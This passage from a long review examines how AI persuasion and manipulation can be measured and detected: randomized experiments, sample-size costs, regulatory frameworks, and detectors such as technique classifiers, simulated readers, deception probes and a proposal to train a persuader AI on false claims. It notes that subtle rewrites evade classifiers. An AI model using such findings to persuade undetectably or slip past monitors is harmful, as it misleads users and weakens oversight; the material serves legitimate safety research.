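Even where strong persuasion leaves a trace in the text, good explanations will share it. A clear, accurate account of vaccine safety that changes the minds of many sceptical parents is strongly persuasive by any measure of its effect, so flagging it is correct if the detector is meant to find strong persuasion.

One reply is to aim at a narrower target. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. The vaccine explanation would presumably not count as manipulative, because parents with more time and information would still endorse the choice. Davidson distinguishes persuasion techniques that work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths from those that work much better for truths. A developer could discourage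 only the first kind. An emotional anecdote can support nearly any conclusion, while a worked calculation that the reader can follow is harder to produce for a false one.

Both ideas describe the right target better than raw strength does. They also bring back the problem of the missing reference standard, because somebody has to work out what readers would endorse under better conditions, or test a technique on claims already known to be true or false. Jones and Bergen suggest that whether rational and manipulative persuasion can be separated may be an empirical question.

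Until someone settles this, the harm from flagging good explanations depends on how the flag is used. Briefly delaying the vaccine text for review does little harm. Removing such texts from training could do a lot, because the model would gradually get worse at explaining true things.

### Whether the flag comes in time

Timing is easy for a single finished text, because the detector can run before anyone reads it. In a conversation, the flag may come too late, because the detector needs several turns to pick up a pattern and the user has already read them. In training, the flag has to come before the reward changes the model.

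Influence over months is harder to deal with. Barnes compared the possible effect of a companion bot to that of a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner, who changes someone's views without making any one memorable argument. She also described people who trust an assistant because it is right about everyday matters, and then let it filter their news. Suppose a user reads five messages a day for 180 days, and each shifts her opinion by 0.02 points on a 100-point scale. If the shifts added up, which is unlikely, the total would be 18 points, more than the average effect of the AI conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. No threshold on single messages would catch this without flagging almost everything.

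The developer has a better chance than any individual reader of noticing a slight bias. Davidson suggests measuring the average sentiment of an AI's text about different groups. If a model's messages about trains are on average 0.02 standard deviations too favourable, no reader could see it, but in a sample of 40,000 independent messages the bias would be four times its standard error. It is hard to decide what counts as "too favourable", because the average has to be compared with something and trains may deserve the favourable treatment. This method also differs from the detector discussed so far, because it tests a model's behaviour across many conversations and doesn't flag particular messages.

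Barnes thought society probably also faced a point of no return, after which those who control persuasive systems could co-opt any attempt to make AI truthful. If so, people would need to adopt and trust their filters before they had clear proof of needing them. That is a difficult request, which makes it more valuable to validate detectors early, while experimenters can still measure the effects of the messages the detectors are meant to catch.

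### Who is able to respond

Even if the flag is correct and comes in time, the reviewer may be no better able to judge the message than the rater was. She is also a person reading a persuasive text, and if the detector is right, she has reason to distrust her impression of it.

A reviewer can have advantages over the rater, though. She can spend a day on a message the rater had three minutes to judge, and she can send the cost figure to a transport economist. Experts in *EuroExec* could still distinguish between the leading models' answers in their own fields, so a specialist can judge much current output. Her employer can also give her a plain list of the message's claims and sources instead of the original text. Most usefully, she may be able to ask whether the decision can wait, whether it can be undone, and whether the ministry has any reason to rely on a source it can't check, instead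 of having to decide whether the message is right.

These advantages disappear when no available person can judge the output. People can still rewrite it, leave it out of training, or refuse to act on it, since none of these requires judging it. A developer could also run an experiment to measure how persuasive the output is, but this would not show whether it is right. All of these responses give up some of the benefit when the output is good. For example, a ministry that never acts on advice its own reviewers can't judge gets no benefit from an AI that is better than they are.

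Davidson accepts a limit of this kind. He thought his approach might let people supervise AIs trained with perhaps a hundred times as much effective computing power as those they could otherwise supervise, but doubted it would work for a superintelligent one. He thought the extra range was useful because people could use the AIs they could still supervise to look for a better solution. The safety argument for flags is more convincing if they are meant to extend oversight for a while than if they are meant to be a permanent defence.

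### What current rules require

The EU's code of practice, Google DeepMind's safety framework and OpenAI's framework treat persuasion differently, but none requires a developer to flag individual outputs. Where they cover persuasion, they mainly deal with testing and monitoring models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most detailed. It is a chapter of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and it applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Every signatory has to assess four risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly where people are "unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". This comes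 close to the problem of output that exceeds a person's judgement.

Signatories commit to evaluating their models before release, setting measurable risk tiers based mainly on capability, and monitoring the models afterwards. Filtering a model's outputs is only one of eight examples of a safety measure. However, a company that relies on such a filter to claim that the risk is acceptable has to test how well the filter works, including when users try to get around it. A company therefore doesn't need a detector, but it must validate any detector it relies on for that claim. Records of flags would also fit into monitoring after release. The signatories' taskforce has discussed manipulation scenarios for testing and drawing on information from real-world use.

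According to the Maltese data protection regulator's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (IDPC, 2026), the EU AI Act separately requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, and chatbot users must know that they are dealing with an AI. The label on AI-generated text is the same however persuasive the text is.

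Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm on a large scale. In March 2026, the company described measuring both how well models manipulate people in experiments and how often they try (Google DeepMind, 2026). Its researchers measured how often models try by counting manipulative tactics in the transcripts. This is close to flagging individual outputs, but they did it to assess the model, not to stop messages from reaching users.

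OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it with levels from low to critical. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Investigators can uncover a network of fake accounts, but they would have no particular reason to notice one honest user receiving an unusually persuasive answer.

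Testing only the model leaves regulators dependent on the choice of test. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that regulators ask which tasks a developer used and how it scored refusals, because a low score on one manipulation task does little to predict scores on the others. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, at least partly because it declined the tasks. Under the EU code, evaluators are supposed to have access to a version of the model with the fewest safety measures, where one exists, which should make it easier to tell whether a model can't manipulate people or merely won't.

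## Measuring persuasion by its effect on people

An experimenter can measure how persuasive a message is by showing it to some people and not to others, then comparing how much their opinions change. This works even if nobody can recognise the message as persuasive, so it provides a reference standard for persuasion that raters can't. However, these experiments are expensive, and experimenters shouldn't test some messages on anyone.

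### How the experiment works

To test the rail message, an experimenter might randomly assign 800 people to read either the message or an unrelated text, and record their support for the line, from 0 to 100, before and after. If average support rises from 40 to 52 among those who read the message and from 40 to 43 among those who read the unrelated text, the persuasive effect is 9 points. The other 3 points would have come without the message, perhaps because the question made people think about trains.

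The comparison depends on random assignment. People who choose to read about high-speed rail may already be coming to support it, but with random assignment the two groups differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. The first rating makes the result more precise by letting the experimenter adjust for people's initial differences. The method works even if every reader would deny that the text influenced them.

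Some details can still distort the result. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, and they gave the control group a conversation too, so that chatting alone could not explain the difference. People leaving before the second rating can also distort the result. If those who dislike being lectured leave early, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group would have been. Only about 5% left, but in two of the studies the rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore recalculated AI's lead under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing, and the AI stayed ahead.

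Their estimates of opinion change came from a model of roughly this form:

*opinion after = opinion before + issue + condition + number of earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + noise*,

where the data determine the weight of each term. The term for the persuader is there because twenty conversations with one gifted debater are not twenty independent tests of debaters.

### AI against five groups of people

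In four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, persuaders tried to convince 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The first three studies covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy and whether to raise the pension age, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The researchers sought strong human opponents. They ran a three-week elimination tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In most groups, the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

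| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
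| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

With about 1,000 conversations per group, each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked and look up what the AI would have said in their place. In a pooled analysis of the two studies, the coaching improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

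Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the human groups. AI's lead was also larger among people who started out less favourable. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Testing a message on supporters will therefore show a smaller effect than testing it on opponents, so the label has to record the audience's starting opinions as well as its nationality.

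### What the number of claims can and cannot explain

The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed affected persuasion, the researchers held one version of the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring the overall average close to the intended length. This version tied with the coached debaters and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

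The restricted AI also made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Persuadees rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, both by nearly 12 points, although it seemed more human to them. These results and the close fit between the number of claims and persuasive effect suggest that the AI wins by delivering more information in the time available. They don't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because the restriction changed length, speed and information at once.

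A count of claims would make a very cheap detector, so it matters what the fit is based on. The figure of 89% describes 13 points on a graph, each of which is the average for a whole condition, such as all the conversations held by elite debaters. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between people. If the conditions' average effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, while individual opinions have one of 25, then perfect knowledge of the condition averages would explain only

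*(3 ÷ 25)² ≈ 1.4%*

of the variation between individuals. A count could fit the averages almost perfectly and still say very little about one conversation.

Within a condition, conversations with more claims might even be less persuasive. A sceptical persuadee asks for more evidence, so her conversation contains more claims, but she still changes her mind less than someone who was easy to convince. The researchers analysed individual conversations and found that AI's lead over humans almost disappeared once they accounted for the number of claims. This is evidence that the number of claims explains why the groups differ, but it doesn't show how often the count would correctly identify the more persuasive of two conversations.

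The condition averages also show that counting claims can be a misleading way to measure persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12, so a detector that counted claims would have scored it well above the debaters, even though it was no more persuasive.

The people being persuaded also did not discount inaccurate claims. An automated system extracted the claims from each conversation and checked them by web search. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on the audience.

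### Donations and the follow-up

The fourth study measured donations. Persuadees talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

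In September 2026 the team invited everyone back, five to ten months after most of the conversations. AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations no longer were. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results.

The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that at least some of the original effect was real, because people in experiments sometimes say what they think the researchers want to hear but are unlikely to keep that up for months. The drop also means that a message's persuasive effect depends on when it is measured. The smaller number is more relevant to a political campaign that contacts voters in spring, and the larger one to a developer who trains on ratings, since raters record their approval within minutes.

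### The price of one label

These results all compare large groups of conversations, but a detector flags single outputs. To find out whether one message has an effect of a given size, an experimenter needs about

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²*.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the message has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and the effect is 5 points, the study needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/5)², or about 390 people per group.

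A test set of 1,000 messages would then need about 390,000 people, plus a control group that all the messages can share. That is about twenty times the number of conversations in the four studies combined. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes probably the largest public experiment of this kind, which had just over 42,000 participants. If each person reads for five minutes and earns £12 an hour, the labels would cost about £390,000 before any fees.

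Two changes reduce the number of participants needed. If the first rating has a correlation of 0.8 with the second, adjusting for the first rating reduces the number to 36% of the original, or about 140 per group. Using a very large shared control group removes most of the uncertainty in the control average and nearly halves the number again. Testing 1,000 messages then takes about 70,000 participants, which is still more than most laboratories could pay for each time they change a detector.

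A 5-point effect relative to no message is also fairly easy to measure. The detector's threshold should separate very strong messages from merely good ones, and their effects may differ by much less. Detecting a 2-point difference between two messages takes about 2,450 people for each, before any savings in sample size. Labels based on effects as small as those left after several months would require about 2,700.

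Conversations pose a problem besides cost. An experimenter can show the rail message to 390 people, but a conversation happens once, with one person, and nobody knows what that person would have believed without it. Other people could read the transcript, but reading an argument between two strangers is different from taking part in one. The smallest unit an experiment can label is therefore a persuader, such as a particular model with particular instructions.

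### Getting by with fewer people

The cheapest alternative is to label groups of messages. A tester divides 1,000 messages by detector score into, say, five bands, and each participant reads one message drawn at random from one band. Detecting a 5-point difference between any two bands takes about 390 people per band, or roughly 2,000 in all. If the top band is no more persuasive than the bottom one, the detector has failed.

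Even if messages in the top band persuade people more, the measured effect is an average. An average of 12 points could mean that every message in the band has an effect of 12 points, or that half have an effect of 20 and the rest 4, in which case half of the flags might be wrong. Comparing bands can therefore show that the scores carry information, but not what the detector's sensitivity or false-positive rate is.

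Pooling gets more out of each participant. A tester might show all 1,000 messages to 20 people each, which takes 20,000 people and gives a very noisy average for every message. If the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, only about 22% of the variation in those averages reflects real differences. But the tester can estimate that share from the data and correct for it. A detector whose scores correlate at 0.3 with the noisy averages would have a true correlation of about

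*0.3 ÷ √0.22 ≈ 0.63*,

or roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with the sampling error of such a test. That is a fairly good description of a detector, from an experiment that couldn't label a single message with confidence.

The same idea improves the estimate for each message. An extreme result from few readers is probably partly luck, so a pooled model moves it towards the average of all messages. For a message with 50 readers, a raw effect of 20 and an overall average of 8, the numbers above give an estimate of about 13. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their estimates for individual persuaders this way. When they repeated the analysis without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant, but chance alone could have produced about 16.

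A tester can also save money by measuring only the messages that the detector scored highest. Testing 20 messages on 390 readers each takes 7,800 people plus a control group, and shows whether the detector's most confident flags are right. It misses persuasive messages that received low scores, unless some participants also read a random sample of the low-scored messages. The tester should also repeat the measurement with new people before calling any message exceptional, because even among 100 equally persuasive messages, the best result would be about 3 points too high by chance.

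### Behaviour, volunteers and things nobody should test

An experiment on opinions may be a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. A detector validated on changes of opinion could therefore miss the messages that get people to sign, pay or vote. The donation study measures something closer to what matters, but Linch objects that a decision about a fraction of a pound may not predict larger ones.

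Results may not carry over between subjects either. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro covered public policy, money and health. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the model had most influence over financial decisions and least over health, where its safety training may have made its answers cautious and repetitive. A detector tested on investment advice would need a new test before use on medical advice.

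The participants are also unusual in that they had signed up for online surveys and were willing to argue with a stranger for a quarter of an hour. AI's lead in Hackenburg's studies held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the team examined, so it doesn't depend on one type of person, but all the participants were volunteers. They also had no relationship with the persuader. A friend or family doctor might do much better than a champion debater, and an AI that someone has talked to every day for a year might also do better than one they have just met.

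The most serious gap is in measuring harmful persuasion. An experimenter can't ethically test which message best persuades people to join a cult, hand over their savings or stop taking their medication, because a successful message would harm the participants. Researchers use harmless stand-ins instead; Akbulut's participants, for example, decided whether to invest in a fictional fund. These help, but the message that works best in such a test may not be the one that would work best in a real scam, where people have more reason to be suspicious. A deceptive AI might also use methods that an ethics committee would forbid, such as the false identities in the Zurich trial. Simulated readers avoid the ethical problem and cost very little, but researchers have to show that they respond as people do, and for the most harmful messages there are no human results to compare them with.

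People who build detectors need transcripts labelled with their effects, but these are hard to obtain even from permitted experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and measures computed from the rest, but not the other transcripts. Those often contain personal data, and the UK AI Security Institute was also concerned that labelled transcripts could be used to train more persuasive models.

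### The dispute over the world outside

Until recently, the evidence showed little difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, and was indistinguishable from zero.

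That average is a poor guide to current systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several of the comparisons used versions of GPT-3. About three-quarters of the variation between results went beyond what chance would produce. Together, the model, the subject and whether people had a conversation or read a single message accounted for most of it, but with only twelve results, three factors can fit well by chance. Two of the twelve results were ratings of how effective people thought a message was, not measurements of its effect on them.

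AI systems have beaten champion debaters, and the debate is now about whether that matters outside the laboratory. Linch thinks experiments show AI performing at or above the level of professional persuaders, but in contrived settings. His overall estimate is lower, somewhere between the median person and the median professional, because he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world. He also defines persuasion much more broadly than Hackenburg does, including building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. The two could therefore agree about every experiment and still rate AI's persuasiveness differently.

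Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that results from experiments do not hold outside the laboratory. His main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied. He also notes that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them got beyond the second level of a six-level scale of how far such operations spread, and that many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. He thinks persuasion is easy in experiments because the subjects have already agreed to listen.

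Simon's position is milder. He accepts that AI can persuade, and cites an average shift of about 10 points in the experiment with 42,000 people, where conversations were 41–52% more effective than single messages. But he thinks the hard part is getting people's attention and then changing views they already hold. He cites an estimate that once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48–75 with AI and $100 by traditional means, which is a useful saving but hardly enough to transform an election.

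David Rand of Cornell University worked on a study in which a chatbot tried to win supporters of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump over to the other side. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), he says that conversations of about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. The article also reports that voters now ask chatbots about candidates on their own initiative, and that campaigns are working to influence the answers. Attention may therefore not always be scarce, since voters who ask a question are already willing to read the reply.

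Much of Tadepalli's evidence concerns reach. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one firm sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. If 1.7% of voters reply, and each of them shifts by the full 10 points seen in the laboratory, average opinion among everyone the campaign texted moves by

*0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points*.

An effect this small would not be visible in an election result or in a poll that misses by four points. Even a randomised trial would need about 340,000 voters per group to detect it. The midterms are therefore good evidence that AI texting did not move many votes, but weak evidence about how it affects the people who reply. The advertisements are even weaker evidence about conversation, because an AI-generated video is a one-way message, and the influence operations in OpenAI's first report used models that are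 now old.

Tadepalli and Simon are probably right about unsolicited political messages, and the experimental results probably hold for people who are already reading. Most of the people a detector is meant to protect are already reading. Raters are paid to read the output closely, and are often recruited through the same kind of online platform that supplies participants for experiments. A minister who asked for advice on railways will read the answer.

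## Detectors that estimate persuasion from the text

A developer can't run an experiment on hundreds of people every time an assistant answers a question, so a detector has to estimate how persuasive a message is before anyone reads it, usually from the text alone. Researchers have built or proposed several kinds of detector, which differ in what they compute and in the labels used to validate them.

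| Detector | What it computes | Possible output for the rail message | Labels for testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique classifier | Whether the text contains known devices of persuasion | "Appeal to fear, second paragraph" | Annotators' markings |
| Effect predictor | How closely the text resembles texts that changed minds | "70% likely to succeed" | Recorded changes of mind, or people's comparisons of texts |
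| Simulated reader | How a language model playing a reader responds | "Support rises from 40 to 52" | Real readers' responses |
| Detector of discovered techniques | Whether the text contains tricks an AI used to sell false claims | "Three times as common in false arguments" | Statements known to be true or false |
| Activation probe | Whether the model's internal state resembles its state when deceiving | "90% likely to be deceptive" | Runs in which the tester knows what the model was doing |

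### Looking for known techniques

A technique classifier searches a text for persuasive devices that people have listed in advance, such as loaded language or appeals to fear. One corpus of news articles has passages labelled with eighteen such devices. Some classifiers identify the device, while others only label the text as persuasive or not.

Modzelewski and colleagues tested yes-or-no detectors on a benchmark called Persuaficial. They began with human texts that annotators had labelled as persuasive or not: paragraphs from news articles, posts by diplomats and officials on X, and arguments from ChangeMyView. Four language models then paraphrased each persuasive text at the same level of persuasion, rewrote it to make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect, rewrote it to be more persuasive, and wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary of it. This gave about 65,000 texts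 in six languages. The same four models served as the detectors, with instructions but no training examples.

The benchmark reports F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

*F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)*.

These are some of the English results:

| Detector and source of the texts | Human | Paraphrased | Subtle | Intensified | Freely written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
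| GPT-4.1 Mini, news | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, news | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, ChangeMyView | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ChangeMyView | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Average F1 across all the English tests was about 20% lower for subtle rewrites than for the human originals, 5% higher for intensified rewrites and 10% higher for freely written texts. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

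Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a sensitivity of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. None of the four detectors clearly beat that F1 on the human ChangeMyView texts, and none beat it on the subtle English rewrites from any source. A detector with a low F1 can still be right about the few texts it flags while missing most of the persuasive ones. The non-persuasive half of each test was the same kind of human text throughout, so the lower F1 on the subtle rewrites must come from the detectors missing more of the persuasive texts. A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4.1 Mini detected less than half as many of the subtle news rewrites as of the human originals.

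The benchmark also contains no AI text that isn't meant to persuade. A developer would run the detector on AI output that is mostly ordinary, so the results don't show how often the detectors would raise false alarms in use. The detectors may have responded partly to AI style. Modzelewski and colleagues compared 196 linguistic features and found that the AI texts had a more varied vocabulary, less repetition and fewer function words such as articles and pronouns. They did not try to separate features of AI persuasion from features of AI writing in general.

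A larger problem is that the labels record only that persuasion is present. Two annotators checked 400 of the generated texts and found that about 98% met the persuasion criteria, but nobody measured readers' opinions. A subtle rewrite might be as effective as the original. The model might instead have removed the text's persuasive force along with the obvious signs, in which case a detector's failure to catch the rewrite matters much less.

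### Learning from recorded changes of mind

An effect predictor is trained on texts with recorded results. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, trained one on ChangeMyView, using the forum's deltas as the record of successful persuasion. For each post, they took one reply that had won a delta and a similarly worded one that hadn't. They used 3,456 posts for training and 807 for testing.

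Their detector works in several steps:

1. A language model reads the post and both replies, and rates each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. These include how influential, attention-grabbing, shareable and truthful it is, and how interesting it would be if it were true.
2. A formula turns the ratings into a predicted change of belief. The researchers fitted it to data from earlier experiments that recorded people's beliefs before and after they read a message.
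3. A random forest takes the ratings and the predicted change. The forest consists of 300 decision trees, each of which asks a series of questions such as "is the attention rating above 3?" and votes on whether the reply won a delta.

The forest was right about 82% of the time with ratings from Google's Gemma 2, and about 73% of the time with ratings from Llama 3 or Mixtral. When the researchers asked the same three models directly which reply was more persuasive, they chose correctly in 57–65% of pairs. A classifier based on word frequencies was right in 56.5%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

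So a language model's ratings seem to contain more information than its own verdict. However, Hoang and colleagues don't report shuffling the order of the winning and losing replies. If the winner usually came first, and the model tended to rate the first reply higher, the forest could have learned to recognise position. Gemma 2's improvement from 57% to 82% is large enough to justify checking for this.

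The labels have weaknesses too. A delta records one person's decision, with no control group. Someone already wavering may award a delta to a mediocre reply, while a strong reply to a stubborn person gets none. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, which most readers of AI output have not done.

Even with perfect labels, a predictor of this kind might flag an AI's reply as strong, but it couldn't show that the reply was more persuasive than any human's. Each decision tree in the forest sorts replies into groups and predicts the outcome that was most common in each group during training. The training replies came from a forum corpus published in 2016, well before modern chatbots. If an AI now wrote a reply twice as persuasive as anything on the forum, its ratings would still stop at 5, so the forest would group it with the best human replies and give it the same score.

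Pauli and colleagues (2025) instead trained their scorer to predict which of two versions of a short text people would judge to use more persuasive language. Such comparisons are cheap to collect, and most people find them easier than giving a score from 1 to 7. But they measure perceived persuasiveness, so a scorer could match its human judges perfectly and still predict poorly how much a text persuades people.

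### Simulated readers

Developers can also estimate a message's effect by using a language model to simulate its readers. A developer could give the rail message to 200 simulated opponents of high-speed rail, record their support before and after, and flag the message if average support rises enough. This works only if the simulated readers respond as people do.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies, each pair consisting of one reply that had earned a delta and one that hadn't. They showed every reply separately to eight models, which played the person who had posted the opinion and answered whether it changed their view. They measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa:

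*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which counts as slight agreement. Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%, and the models matched the posters about 54–59% of the time.

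The models erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had changed the poster's mind, but also 75% of those that hadn't. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%. When Chen and colleagues instead asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer replies, and Gemini's figures fell to 24% and 17%. This change had much the same effect as raising a detector's threshold, since Gemini raised fewer false alarms but also found far fewer of the successful replies.

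Some of the disagreement has identifiable causes. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models, but replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Assertive wording helped only with people. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of simulated posters, though only about 1% of replies were purely emotional. The models also agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people, so averaging several models would leave their shared errors in place, just as hiring more raters leaves the raters' shared errors in place.

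A low kappa is partly to be expected, however, because each label comes from one person. Suppose half the replies would convince 65% of people in the poster's position and the other half would convince 35%. A simulated reader that knew which group each reply belonged to would match individual posters only 65% of the time, for a kappa of 0.30, even though it would be a perfect guide to average effects on those replies. A fair test would need to compare the models with other people's predictions of the poster's reaction, or with average effects from an experiment. The result still counts against using one simulated reader as a substitute for one person. The reversed response to new vocabulary is harder to excuse, because it suggests that the models' averages would be wrong in a consistent direction.

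### A reader with an explicit belief state

A plain language model generates its opinion of the rail line anew each time from the conversation so far, and has no fixed place to store it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called PersuasionTrace, which includes a reader that stores its beliefs separately.

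The beliefs form a Bayesian network, which is a set of statements with probabilities and links between them. For the rail message, the main statement might be "the government should build the line", with links to "the line would pay for itself" and "better buses would help more people". When a message arrives, the system updates the network in three steps:

1. A language model breaks the message into separate claims. For each claim, it estimates which beliefs the claim bears on, how strongly it supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
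2. A fixed rule adjusts the probabilities. A relevant claim moves them further, and each simulated reader is more responsive to one style of argument than to the others.
3. A language model turns the updated beliefs into a reply.

The researchers also collected conversations between people and GPT-5 in which people reported their belief after every message. The people fell into two groups of similar size: those whose beliefs barely changed, and those whose beliefs changed a lot early on and then partly reverted.

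To compare simulated readers with people, Moore and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the belief reports, and rate from 0 to 100 how human the persuadee seemed. Real people averaged 80.0 and the reader with the belief network averaged 81.3. A plain language model scored 64.7, and one that had a description of the network in its instructions, but no rule for updating it, scored 64.2. The explicit updating seems to account for the improvement.

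These scores show that the reader looks human to another language model, which is weaker than showing that it predicts people. In a small separate test that came closer to measuring prediction, 76 people reported their beliefs about one proposition and several related statements, and the researchers replayed the conversations with simulated readers that started from similar beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points on a 100-point scale for the reader with the network and about 14.5 for each of the other two. Predicting from other people with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 15.1. The three kinds of reader were practically tied, and the researchers treat the test as a pilot.

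A test with a trivial persuader may be more useful. This persuader is a program that only repeats "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" along with the proposition. The plain model's belief moved 7.6 points more for this program than for GPT-5, while the reader with the network moved 6.9 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain model's belief went from 3% to 92% under repetition but hardly moved when GPT-5 argued the case. Among six persuaders, five of them leading models, the trivial program ranked second with the plain model as reader and last with the network.

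Anyone who builds a simulated reader can run this test cheaply and without human participants. Passing is only a minimum requirement, but failing is a strong reason not to use the reader, because a detector built on it would flag empty repetition as powerful persuasion. The networks also take work to build. The team made 27, one for each proposition, while an assistant may discuss thousands of topics in a day. The networks also leave out trust and personal relationships.

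### Davidson's proposal

All the detectors so far look for techniques that people already know about or learn from persuasion that has already happened. Davidson proposed finding new techniques before a released model uses them. He describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false but that the participants probably can't judge. In a secure environment, they train a persuader AI to convince people of both kinds, rewarding it whenever someone believes it.
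2. An analyser AI studies the conversations and describes the techniques the persuader used. Each description has to be clear enough for a person to check whether a passage contains the technique.
3. The researchers train a narrow detector AI to recognise those techniques.
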